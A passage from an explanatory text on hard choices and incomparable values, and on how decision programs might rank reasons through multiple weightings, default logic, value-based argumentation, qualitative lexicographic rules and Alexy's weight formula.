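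The main reply, from Chang's *Hard Choices*, is that one cannot choose rationally between incomparable options. In Raz's own example, a pear and a banana are incomparable, and wanting the pear makes it rational to choose it. Chang objects that if the want was relevant from the start, it has already counted in the comparison, and using it again counts it twice. If it was not relevant, bringing it in changes the question. Raz can answer that choosing an option is rational as long as it is not worse than the alternative. Chang thinks this works only when "not worse" is the result of a comparison, and incomparability means that the comparison failed.

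Chang's own view is that the list of possible rankings is one short. The student's options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She explains this with two questions about the difference in value between two things:

| Relation | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
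| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Chang argues that two reasons can be comparable even when neither is stronger and they are not equally strong. On her view, values have qualities as well as amounts, and we have no reason to expect them to behave like weights, where any difference favours one side.

To show that things on a par are comparable, Chang asks us to compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Now imagine a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. Chang assumes that a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with each sculptor before the last, including Michelangelo.

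In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) replies that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". It looks like the ancient puzzle about heaps, where if removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then a single grain must still be one. Chang anticipated the objection, but her argument needs a reason why a series of small changes preserves comparability when it doesn't preserve a heap.

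The philosopher John Broome thinks vagueness explains the hard cases themselves. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that joining is better than staying. Step 1 of the small-improvement argument then claims too much, because it treats an indeterminate claim as false. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument gives no way to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

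Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose that possible postings are lined up from useless to decisive for the war, and each is compared with staying. The worst are clearly worse than staying, and the best are clearly better. Suppose also that the ones in the middle are incomparable with staying. If the upper edge of this middle zone is blurred, then for some posting near it, it is false that staying is better and indeterminate whether the posting is better. But Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that if it is false that staying is better, and not false that the posting is better, then the posting is better. The principle would therefore make the edge sharp. Since Broome is sure that the edge is blurred, he concludes that there is no incomparable zone.

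The principle is the weak point. Someone who believes in incomparability can reply that ruling out "staying is better" still leaves two possibilities, that the posting is better and that neither is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle and advises caution about Broome's conclusion. Chang objects to the appeal to vagueness for a different reason. When a word is vague, we may sharpen it however we like, as a researcher might choose how few hairs a person must have to count as bald. But it is hard to believe that the student could settle his dilemma by deciding how to use the word "better".

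Finally, the options may have an ordinary ranking that we can't see. Paul Forrester defends this view, which easily explains the third step of the argument. If two distant towers look about the same height, adding a brick to one doesn't help us say which is taller, although one may well be. Chang replies that we sometimes have authority over the answer. For example, you decide which dessert tastes better to you right now, and after trying both you may still judge that neither does, even with cream on the pie. This is a good reply for desserts, but Chang extends it to cases like the student's only by analogy. The student has no such authority over what morality requires, so ignorance may still explain many moral dilemmas.

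### What a program can store

If the student's three judgements are right, no program can represent them by giving each option one number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so joining and staying must get the same number, because neither is better. The better posting must get a higher number than ordinary joining, so it also gets a higher number than staying, which contradicts the third judgement.

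Adding a margin doesn't solve the problem. If the program treats options as unranked whenever their scores differ by less than two points, it can leave joining and staying unranked. But if the better posting scores less than two points above the ordinary one, the program will leave those two unranked as well, even though one is clearly better.

A program can represent all three judgements if it stores several weightings and ranks one option above another only when every weighting does. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) develops this idea from a proposal by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible ways of ranking options to the members of a jury. Each weighting in the program corresponds to one juror.

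Suppose we score each of the student's options from 0 to 10 for how much it helps his mother and how much it helps the war effort. We would accept any weight from 40 to 60 per cent for the war effort, with the rest going to his mother. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Mother | War | Total if the war gets 40% | Total if the war gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
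| Join, ordinary posting | 3 | 7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Join, better posting | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Join, decisive posting | 3 | 10 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Join, stuck in an office | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The totals change linearly with the weight, so only the two ends of the range need checking. Staying beats the ordinary posting at 40 per cent and loses to it at 60, so the program leaves them unranked. The better posting beats the ordinary one at both ends but beats staying only at 60, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The decisive posting is a large enough improvement to rank above staying, because it beats staying at both ends.

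The program also ranks staying above the office job. Dominance alone could not do this, because the office job is slightly more useful to the war. Pareto optimisation, a common method, has the same limitation. It discards every option that another one dominates and keeps the rest. Wang points out that it can keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since the cake is better in one respect. The method may therefore leave some very easy choices unresolved.

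Ranking by unanimity is transitive, as in any partial order. If all the weightings put A above B and B above C, they all put A above C. Being unranked is not transitive, because staying is unranked against both the ordinary posting and the better one, yet those two are ranked against each other. A program that stores several weightings handles both parity and incomparability without difficulty, although neither is transitive. This counts against Laitinen and Sahlgren's (2023) argument that parity poses an extra challenge for robots because it isn't transitive.

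Intervals are a simpler alternative. The program stores the lowest and highest total for each option and ranks one option above another only if their intervals don't overlap. This also allows gaps in the ranking, since staying (4.4 to 5.6) overlaps with the ordinary posting (4.6 to 5.4). But the better posting (5.0 to 6.0) overlaps with the ordinary one too, so the program can't rank them, even though both weightings put the better posting higher. This happens because the intervals don't record which total came from which weighting.

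Choosing different intervals doesn't always help. Suppose staying also has a slightly improved version, and neither improved option beats the original version of the other. Under the no-overlap rule, the better posting beats the ordinary posting only if its interval starts after the ordinary posting's ends. The better posting doesn't beat staying, so staying's interval can't end before the better posting's starts, and must therefore end later than the ordinary posting's. By the same reasoning, the improved version of staying beats staying but not the ordinary posting, so the ordinary posting's interval must end later than staying's. Both can't be true, so no intervals fit these judgements.

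Even with several weightings, somebody has to choose the range. If the war's share can fall to 30 per cent, the decisive posting scores 5.1 against 6.2 for staying, and the two become unranked. The boundary between ranked and unranked options is also unrealistically sharp. With a range of 40 to 60 per cent, a posting beats staying once its war score passes 9.5, and nobody's moral judgement is that exact. Broome would see this as evidence that the boundaries are vague.

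The program can store the same weightings under any of the four readings, but what the weightings represent and what to do when they conflict depend on the reading.

| Reading | What a weighting stands for | What to do when weightings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | One of the rankings used to record the gap | Choose either option |
| Parity | A permissible way of trading one value against another | Ask a person to commit to one option |
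| Vagueness | One way of making "better" precise | Choose a precise meaning and apply it |
| Ignorance | A guess at the one correct weighting | Find out more, or average the guesses |

If every weighting between 40 and 60 per cent is equally likely to be correct, the average weighting is 50 per cent. Staying and the ordinary posting then tie at 5.0, and the better posting wins with 5.5. A program built on the ignorance reading would therefore recommend that the student go to war because of a small improvement in the posting, while on the other readings that improvement doesn't settle the question.

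### Trading down in small steps

A program that cannot rank some options against each other needs a rule for choosing between them. The strictest rule allows an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative, which excludes both options in an unranked pair. A more permissive rule, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximization, allows any option that is not worse than any other.

The permissive rule has a well-known problem when choices come one after another. Suppose the program starts with the better posting, swaps it for staying, and then swaps staying for the ordinary posting. The rule allows both swaps because staying is unranked against either posting. The program now has an option worse than the one it started with under every weighting. If it then pays a small fee to get the better posting back, it is back where it started with less money, and the cycle can begin again.

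Philosophers have answered this objection in several ways. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that careers reward people who stay in them, so somebody who keeps switching between law and music has misunderstood what makes either worth choosing. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, committing to one creates a new reason to choose it, which stops the person from switching back and forth. Broome argues that choosing law over a good career in music also rules out less successful careers in music. People can still change their minds, but only by disowning the earlier choice.

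Broome's answer is the easiest to turn into a rule for a program. The program records every option it has held or turned down, and never ends up with one that ranks below any of them. After it swaps the better posting for staying, it has to refuse the ordinary posting, which stops the cycle.

Under this rule, the program always has a permitted choice. Suppose its current option is not worse than anything on the record, and someone offers the program a new one. If the current option is not worse than the new one, the program can keep it. If it is worse, the program can accept the new option, which can't be worse than anything on the record. If it were, the current option would be worse than that same thing too.

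The drawback is that a program's choices now depend on which options it has already turned down. Two programs with the same weightings may therefore choose differently, and someone who sees only the latest choice may find it arbitrary. The program also has to clear its record when its user genuinely changes their mind, or it will hold them to decisions they no longer agree with.

Caspar Hare found a related puzzle about chance. Suppose a coin toss decides the student's future, and he can choose between two gambles:

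- **Gamble X:** heads gives him the better posting, and tails lets him stay with slightly more help for his mother (9 instead of 8).
- **Gamble Y:** heads lets him stay as before, and tails gives him the ordinary posting.

Whichever way the coin lands, the two gambles' results are unranked. But gamble X offers an improved version of both options, and Hare thinks that we should take it. A program that averages the results under each weighting also favours X, which scores 5.6 against 5.1 when the war gets 40 per cent of the weight, and 5.4 against 4.9 when it gets 60 per cent. A program that compared the gambles only result by result could not rank them.

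### Hard choices for artificial agents

Bryce Goodman argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that parity sets a permanent limit on what AI can decide. Machine learning systems are trained to maximise or minimise a single number. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so these systems can't represent options that are on a par. Goodman adds that people settle such choices by committing themselves, which he thinks no machine can do for them.

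The first part of this argument applies only to programs that rely on one number, so it doesn't apply to the student's example, which uses several. The part about commitment still applies, because it doesn't depend on how a program represents its options.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. One definition requires a program to give men and women who would do the job well the same chance of a recommendation, while another requires it to recommend men and women at the same rate. Researchers have proved that several attractive definitions are in general incompatible, and Goodman infers that some of them are on a par. But incompatibility doesn't establish parity, because one of two incompatible definitions can still be better, and Chang herself distinguishes incompatibility from incomparability. Goodman would need a small-improvement argument about the definitions themselves. Dobbe,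 Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, also use Chang's work to discuss the design of AI systems, but they treat uncertainty about values as a problem of vagueness.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices. She thinks flipping a coin is acceptable when the options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but never when they are on a par, in which case the machine needs a person. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's view that a machine can't replace a person's commitment even if it correctly predicts how they would commit, because committing changes what that person has reason to do later.

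Her research group at Oxford has been trying to build this into software. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, the project began as a one-year study with simplified models. For example, the system would flag a hard choice between two job candidates and ask the hiring committee which values matter most. The committee's answer would also shape later decisions. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares AI systems to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The choices may be reasonable, but the child loses the chance to decide what sort of person to become.

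Wang agrees that current AI agents can't identify hard choices but doubts that people should always step in. A self-driving car might meet many hard choices on a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous. He also thinks a coin toss is fine for a minor hard choice, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but often inappropriate for one like the student's. A programmer who accepts this needs a measure of how much is at stake as well as a test for gaps in the ranking. Truth-Teller's grade of criticality is a rough measure of this kind.

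Language models can describe a choice as hard and give reasons for each side, but Wang does not count this as identifying a hard choice, because the model is predicting text instead of weighing objectives of its own. If a model only gives advice, the accuracy of its description matters more than whether it has its own objectives to weigh.

Gaps also affect what a program can learn from people's choices. Someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, or may have found the two cities incomparable and picked at random. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine that learns from their choices, because they may choose differently each time. Developers often train language models on such forced choices between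 two answers. Letting people say that they can't rank the answers would help, but Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell a gap from a tie or from not knowing.

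## How can a program rank reasons without numbers?

A program can record which reasons are stronger than others without measuring any of them. It then needs a method for reaching a verdict from that ranking, and Truth-Teller had no such method. One family of methods turns reasons into rules with exceptions, another ranks the values behind arguments, and a third sorts reasons into levels of importance.

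### Reasons as default rules

A default rule, such as "if it is a bird, it can fly", holds unless something overrides it. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised a logic for such rules. In the book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty adapts it to explain how reasons support actions.

To model Ross's accident case, a program needs two rules. The promise rule requires you to meet your friend if you promised to. The accident rule requires you to miss the meeting if that is the only way to help the victims. The program also needs two facts: that you made the promise and that the accident has happened. Finally, it needs a priority order that puts the accident rule above the promise rule.

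Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, calls any set of rules that the program might act on a scenario. To test a scenario, the program takes the facts and adds the conclusions of the rules in the scenario. A rule passes if it meets three conditions:

- **Triggering:** The facts and added conclusions establish the rule's premise.
- **No conflict:** They do not contradict the rule's conclusion.
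- **No defeat:** They do not trigger a stronger rule with a contrary conclusion.

The scenario is acceptable if the rules that pass are exactly the rules it contains. With two rules, there are four scenarios to test.

| Scenario | Rules that pass | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | Accident rule | No |
| Promise rule only | None | No |
| Accident rule only | Accident rule | Yes |
| Both rules | None | No |

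In the scenario with the promise rule alone, the accident rule defeats the promise rule but conflicts with its conclusion, so neither rule passes. Only the scenario with the accident rule alone is acceptable, so the program concludes that you should miss the meeting. For Horty, the premise of any triggered rule is a reason, so your promise still counts as one. The program can keep it on record, along with Ross's point that you owe your friend something to make up for breaking it.

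Horty also requires support to start from the facts. Otherwise the rule "if A, then A" would pass in a scenario containing only that rule, and the program would derive A without evidence.

### When neither rule has priority

In the case of Sartre's student, one rule supports staying with his mother, another supports joining the Free French, and neither has priority. The scenario that contains only the rule for staying is acceptable because its conclusion blocks the rule for joining, and no stronger rule defeats the rule for staying. The scenario that contains only the rule for joining is acceptable for the same reason. The program therefore has two acceptable conclusions that contradict each other.

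The program could pick one scenario arbitrarily. Under what Horty calls the credulous approach, it accepts every obligation that at least one scenario supports, so it concludes that the student ought to stay and also that he ought to join. Under the sceptical approach, it accepts only what every scenario supports, so it reaches neither conclusion. Thomason (2012), in a review also titled *Reasons as Defaults*, writes that Horty shows both approaches to be viable accounts of what people ought to do. But the student still has to act, and Thomason points out that what several plans share may not be a coherent plan.

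The sceptical approach can also lead to conclusions too readily. Suppose your parents have half a million dollars each. Your brother says that he will inherit your father's money and you will inherit your mother's. Your sister says that she will inherit your mother's money and you will inherit your father's. Both siblings are usually reliable, so there is one acceptable scenario for each story. You inherit half a million in both, but Horty doubts that you should put a deposit on a yacht, since both stories may be wrong. A program that reports a shared conclusion should therefore also show the arguments behind it.

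Default logic handles the small-improvement argument well. The programmer can rank the rule for joining with a better posting above the rule for joining with an ordinary one, and leave both unranked against the rule for staying. But the priority order records only which rules are stronger, so it doesn't distinguish two equally strong reasons from two that can't be compared.

### Where the priorities come from

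Priorities may reflect how authoritative, reliable or specific a rule is, and a program can also derive them from other rules. Suppose a colleague advises Victor that a young firm's income comes first, while his bar association puts the client's rights first. The program represents each piece of advice as a default rule about which reason has priority. Another rule ranks the bar association's advice above the colleague's. The program can then conclude that the client's right to know is a stronger reason than the fee, and therefore that Victor should tell the client.

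A specific rule usually takes priority over a general one. In Horty's example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but you ought to if you are served asparagus. The second rule is more specific, so it defeats the first when asparagus is served.

An older approach, which ranks whole situations instead of rules, has trouble with this example, as Parent explains in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026). On that approach, you ought to do whatever you do in the best situations, so the rule against eating with your fingers means that nobody does so in those situations. But in the best situations with asparagus, people do eat with their fingers. The best situations overall must therefore contain no asparagus, which implies that you ought not to be served any. Parent's solution is to rank situations separately by how ideal and how normal they are.

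The rules themselves are harder to obtain. Thomason thinks nobody has a good account of how a person or program would learn them, because it is unclear when a counterexample refutes a default rule and when it is an exception.

### Ranking values instead of rules

Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), starts from disagreements in which neither side can prove the other wrong. People can accept the same arguments and still reach different conclusions because they rank the values behind those arguments differently.

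In Bench-Capon's framework, each argument promotes a value, some arguments attack others, and each audience has its own ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. *Value-based argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) uses the same rule.

Bench-Capon's example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin in an accident. To avoid a coma, he enters the home of Carla, who is also diabetic, and takes some of hers. A simplified version has four arguments:

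| Argument | Value | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Need: Hal may take the insulin because he could die without it | Life | Nothing |
| Ownership: the insulin belongs to Carla | Property | Need |
| Danger: Carla could die without her insulin | Life | Need |
| Supply: Carla has plenty of insulin | Fact | Danger |

Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest, because denying facts is wishful thinking. The program accepts an argument if every successful attack on it comes from an argument that the program has rejected.

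For an audience that ranks life above property, the ownership argument's attack on the need argument fails. The danger argument's attack on need would succeed, since danger and need both promote life, but the supply argument defeats the danger argument. The program therefore accepts that Hal may take the insulin. It also accepts the ownership argument, because nothing attacks it, so Carla may still have a claim to compensation.

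For an audience that ranks property above life, the attack from ownership succeeds and Hal may not take the insulin. If Carla had none to spare, the supply argument would disappear and neither audience would accept that Hal may take it. So the program can show people whether they disagree about values or about facts.

Arguments can also attack each other in a circle. Frolov, in *On the Bench-Capon Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, notes that an audience still gets exactly one set of acceptable arguments if no circle consists entirely of arguments for the same value. If the audience has ranked all the values, any circle that mixes values contains an argument attacking one for a higher value, and the circle breaks because that attack fails.

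Sartre's student has an argument from freedom for joining the Free French and an argument from family for staying with his mother, and each attacks the other. An audience that ranks freedom above family accepts that he should join, and one with the opposite ranking accepts that he should stay. If he can't rank the two values, both attacks succeed and he has two acceptable positions, as in default logic.

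The basic framework also gives all arguments for the same value equal strength. It can't rank a solemn oath above Ross's trivial promise unless the programmer splits the value of keeping promises in two. *Preference Based Argumentation: Arguments Supporting Multiple Values* allows each argument to promote several values. *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024) attaches values and weights to the statements used to build arguments.

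Someone also has to defend the ranking of values. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, uses the fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who plays and will starve in winter unless the ant shares its food. Preferring pleasure to life isn't obviously immoral, since Achilles chose glory and an early death over a long, obscure life, and nobody thought the worse of him. For a more objective ranking, Bench-Capon turns to Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts basic needs such as food before higher ones such as self-fulfilment, so working takes priority over playing.

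The same ranking seems to require the ant to give up its winter feast to keep the grasshopper alive. Bench-Capon objects that this ignores why the grasshopper needs food. The grasshopper chose to play when it should have worked, and feeding it would condone that choice. A ranking of needs cannot account for this unless the programmer adds an argument about responsibility.

### From Franklin's list to levels of importance

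Unlike default logic and value-based argumentation, an older method takes account of the number of reasons on each side. Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues (2008), in *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons*, trace it to a letter that Benjamin Franklin wrote to the scientist Joseph Priestley in 1772. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, one for reasons in favour and one for reasons against, and filled them in over several days. He then looked for reasons of equal weight on opposite sides and struck them out. If one reason for seemed equal to two reasons against, he struck out all three. The reasons that remained showed him which side was stronger.

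Striking out one reason against another of equal strength needs no numbers, but striking out one against two requires a judgement about how much stronger the single reason is, which comes close to saying that it weighs twice as much as either of the others.

Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, avoid such judgements by sorting reasons into levels. They assume that the levels are so far apart that a weaker reason is negligible beside a stronger one. They compare options by six rules:

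| Rule | How it compares two options |
|---|---|
| Pareto | Compare each option's strongest reason for, then each option's strongest reason against. An option wins if it does better on one comparison and no worse on the other. |
| BiPoss | Count a reason against one option as a reason for the other. The option with the strongest reason on its side wins. |
| Impl | Look only at the highest level that contains any reason. Option A is at least as good as B if A has a reason for it there whenever B does, and B has a reason against it there whenever A does. |
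| Discri | Strike out the reasons that both options share, then apply BiPoss. |
| BiLexi | Find the highest level where the options have different numbers of reasons for or against. An option wins if it has at least as many reasons for and no more against. |
| Lexi | At each level, subtract the number of reasons against from the number for. The higher score at the first level where the scores differ wins. |

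Suppose Luka is choosing between two gyms that are equally and very expensive. One has a squash court, a minor advantage, and an inconvenient location, a more serious drawback. The other has neither. Under Pareto, the gym with the court wins because it has a reason in its favour. The location makes no difference, since the price is the strongest reason against both gyms. BiPoss and Impl give a tie because the price outweighs every other reason. Discri, BiLexi and Lexi remove the price from the comparison and favour the gym with the better location.

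Dubois and colleagues prove that, among rules meeting some basic conditions, Lexi is the only one with all of these properties:

- It ranks every pair of options, allowing ties, and its rankings are transitive.
- Adding the same reason to both options never changes the result.
- It agrees with BiPoss whenever BiPoss favours one option.
- It leaves the ranking of single reasons unchanged.

### The student's choice under each rule

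Suppose Sartre's student has one very strong reason to join the Free French, to help free his country. He also has one very strong reason not to join, his mother's need for him, and two weak ones, that he would miss a friend's wedding and lose the deposit on his room. The programmer can enter these three considerations either as reasons against joining or as reasons for staying.

| Rule | Entered as reasons against joining | Entered as reasons for staying |
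|---|---|---|
| Pareto | No ranking | Tie |
| BiPoss | Tie | Tie |
| Impl | No ranking | Tie |
| Discri | Tie | Tie |
| BiLexi | No ranking | Stay |
| Lexi | Stay | Stay |

In the first version, staying has no reasons for or against it. BiPoss gives a tie because the strongest reasons on the two sides are at the same level. Discri also gives a tie, since the options share no reasons to strike out. Pareto, Impl and BiLexi give no ranking because joining has a stronger case both for and against it than staying does. Lexi cancels his country against his mother, then ranks staying higher because of the two weak reasons.

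In the second version, joining has one very strong reason for it, while staying has one very strong reason and two weak ones. BiLexi can now cancel the two very strong reasons, and it selects staying because of the two weak ones. It left the choice open in the first version, even though the facts are the same. A programmer who uses BiLexi to detect hard choices therefore has to describe the reasons consistently.

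Dubois and colleagues think a random choice makes sense when two options are equally attractive. They think choosing randomly would be unsatisfactory when the options are incomparable, meaning they cannot be ranked against each other, because either choice leaves the person with something to regret.

Default logic gives two acceptable scenarios for this example if the two strong reasons are unranked against each other and both rank above the weak ones. The wedding and the deposit add nothing to the case for staying, because the rule for joining is stronger than either and defeats both, even in the scenario where the student stays. With value-based argumentation, the verdict depends on how the audience ranks the values. The student should join if freedom ranks above family, friendship and money, and stay if any of those three ranks above freedom.

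Lexi gives the clearest verdict, but only by treating the two strong reasons as equal because they are on the same level. If they are on a par or incomparable, a wedding and a lost deposit shouldn't settle whether he fights for his country. This is the small-improvement argument again, and BiLexi fits it better because it gives no ranking in the first version.

### Which rule do people follow?

Bonnefon and colleagues asked 62 adults to make 33 choices about trading stamps from an imaginary country. Four of the stamps were rare and four were common. Receiving a rare stamp was a strong reason for a trade, and giving one away was a strong reason against it. Receiving or giving away a common stamp was a weak reason for or against it. Participants could choose either option, say they were indifferent and would accept a random choice, or say they could not decide and would not accept one.

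The experiment compared the six rules with a version of Impl that first removes shared reasons, and with simple tallying, which counts reasons regardless of their importance. Lexi predicted 77 per cent of the answers and was the best predictor for each of the 62 participants. BiLexi was always second best.

These five choices show how people treated strong and weak reasons, as percentages of answers:

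| Proposed trade | Accept | Refuse | Indifferent | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one rare stamp for another | 3 | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Make the same swap and receive a common stamp | 73 | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| Make the same swap and give away a common stamp | 3 | 83 | 0 | 14 |
| Give away four common stamps for a rare one | 79 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Give away a rare stamp for four common ones | 0 | 86 | 7 | 7 |

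Giving away an extra common stamp resembles the student's case, but has one weak reason against instead of two. Lexi correctly predicts that most people refuse. Some of them may have disliked parting with a rare stamp, since far more people refused the plain swap than accepted it. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that people value what they already own more highly, or that strong negative reasons weigh more than strong positive ones. The common stamp still clearly mattered, because refusals rose from 34 to 83 per cent when people had to give one away.

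Receiving a common stamp raised acceptance from 3 to 73 per cent, so for most participants a small improvement settled the choice between two rare stamps. Lexi predicts this, but all the stamps served the same purpose of improving a collection. The result doesn't show that people would choose between a mother and a country in the same way.

Participants also sometimes could not choose. In one case, they could give up two rare stamps for one rare stamp, or one rare stamp for four common ones. Lexi ranks the trade for common stamps higher, while BiLexi gives no ranking. Among participants, 45 per cent chose the common stamps and another 45 per cent could not decide.

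### Can many weak reasons outweigh a strong one?

Under each of the six rules except Pareto, no number of weaker reasons can outweigh one stronger reason. The same is true of default logic and value-based argumentation in their basic forms, and of Truth-Teller's rule when criticality comes first. Pareto can let a weaker reason prevail, as when Luka's squash court prevailed over the inconvenient location, but it never adds weak reasons together. If every reason has its own level, Lexi decides between two options by the strongest reason that distinguishes them. Psychologists call this method Take the Best.

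T. M. Scanlon supports such a priority with a well-known example. Jones, a technician, is trapped in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching. If the viewers' small losses could together outweigh his agony, the right decision would depend on the size of the audience.

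Lexi also makes a program's verdict harder to manipulate. If weak reasons add up, someone can change the verdict by padding the list with trivial considerations or by describing one consideration in several ways. Under Lexi, this works only when the stronger reasons cancel out.

The stamp experiment offers limited support. In the four choices that directly set one rare stamp against four common ones, between 79 and 90 per cent of answers favoured the rare stamp. But if people were adding up values, with 5 for a rare stamp and 1 for a common one, they would give the same answer as Lexi in all 33 choices, because the common stamps never make a difference of more than 4. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to offer more common stamps, perhaps fifty.

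One objection to lexical priority is that it can treat nearly identical reasons very differently. A hundred pains could range from agony to a mild itch, each barely less severe than the one before. If a program sorts them into two levels, the boundary falls between two nearly identical pains. Sparing one person the pain just above the boundary then takes priority over sparing a million people the pain just below it. Dubois and colleagues assume big steps between levels, but this series has none.

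Speed limits provide another objection to lexical priority. Alastair Norcross points out that lowering them would save lives and only slightly inconvenience each driver, yet most people don't think we have to do it. A defender of lexical priority can reply that each person faces only a small risk of death, which is a weak reason. But across millions of journeys, these risks make some deaths almost certain. The program's verdict would then depend on whether someone had entered one expected death or millions of tiny risks.

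A compromise would let reasons add up only when they are fairly close in strength. Suppose ten medium reasons can outweigh one strong reason, and ten weak reasons can outweigh one medium reason, but no number of weak reasons can outweigh a strong one. A hundred weak reasons should then outweigh ten medium ones, since ten weak reasons outweigh each medium one. But the ten medium reasons outweigh the strong reason, which outweighs the hundred weak ones. The ranking is circular, so it isn't even a partial order. To avoid this, a programmer has to let enough weak reasons outweigh a strong one, or set a threshold so that no number of reasons below it can outweigh a reason above it.

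## Can strengths be given as numbers and added up?

If each reason has a number and a program adds the numbers on each side, its ranking can never be circular, because totals always fall in order. The program can also compare groups of reasons of any size. But enough weak reasons will outweigh any strong one, and somebody has to supply the numbers.

### What adding requires

To add Victor's reasons, a program has to measure them all on one ratio scale, with a shared unit and a fixed zero. A program that uses only the differences between options doesn't need the fixed zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

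Adding strengths also requires that the reasons not overlap. In *"Adding Up" Reasons* (2021), Nair discusses an example by the economist Itai Sher in which a treatment would prolong a patient's life by at least one year, and also by at least two years. Each fact is a reason to take the treatment, but adding their strengths counts the first year twice. Victor's list may also involve double counting. It contains both the client's right to know of his inexperience and the information a buyer needs, which surely includes his inexperience.

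### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, devised a well-known formula for courts that have to balance one constitutional right or public interest against another. He grades the interference with each of them as light, moderate or serious, and codes the grades as 1, 2 and 4. He then multiplies this number by an abstract weight, which is the importance of the right or interest apart from the case, and by the reliability of the evidence, which is 1, ½ or ¼. The formula divides one product by the other:

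weight of A relative to B = (interference with A × abstract weight of A × reliability for A) ÷ (interference with B × abstract weight of B × reliability for B)

A prevails if the result is above 1, and B prevails if it is below 1.

One of Alexy's examples is a law that makes tobacco companies print health warnings. He rates the interference with the companies' freedom to run their business as light (1) and the danger to health without such a law as serious (4). If the abstract weights are equal and the evidence is certain on both sides, the companies' freedom has a relative weight of 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, so the law is justified. If the evidence about smoking had a reliability of only ¼, the result would be 1 ÷ (4 × ¼) = 1, a tie, which Alexy leaves to the legislature.

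When several rights or interests are on the same side, an extended version of the formula adds their products. The verdict can then depend on which numbers stand for the grades. Suppose Victor's business is close to collapse, so both money and professional standing are serious reasons for silence. Three of his reasons for telling are moderate, and the fourth, future goodwill, is light. The abstract weights and the reliability are all 1.

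| Codes for light, moderate, serious | Telling | Silence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Stay silent |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Tell |

Both codings put the grades in the same order, so the grades alone don't settle the case. A serious reason is worth two moderate ones in one coding and only one and a half in the other. Alexy doubles the numbers because he thinks a right resists interference more and more strongly as the interference grows. Even if he is right, that supports any sequence with growing steps, such as 1, 3 and 9, not only doubling.

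The codes can matter even with one right on each side, because the formula multiplies grades. A moderate interference with a right of moderate abstract weight scores 2 × 2 = 4, and a serious interference with a right of low abstract weight scores 4 × 1 = 4. If we code the grades as 1, 2 and 3 instead, the scores are 4 and 3, so the two no longer tie.

A sensible precaution is to run the program with several codings and accept a verdict only if they all agree. Checking whether reasons overlap can matter just as much. If the buyer's information is part of the client's right to know, removing it lowers the score for telling to 5, so silence scores higher under both codings.

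### An argument for adding

Alexy's formula assumes that strengths can be added. Wedgwood, in *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem* (2022), derives this from more basic assumptions. On his view, every reason comes from a value, which is a respect in which one option can be better than another. Someone choosing between two Italian restaurants might care about the quality of the food and the price. For each value, we measure how strongly it favours each option. We also want an overall measure of how much reason there is for each option. Wedgwood makes four assumptions about these measures:

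- Each measure is on an interval scale.
- Each measure scores a gamble as the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and all the measures use the same probabilities.
- If every value favours two options equally, there is equal reason for them overall.
- If A dominates B on these values, there is more reason for A overall.

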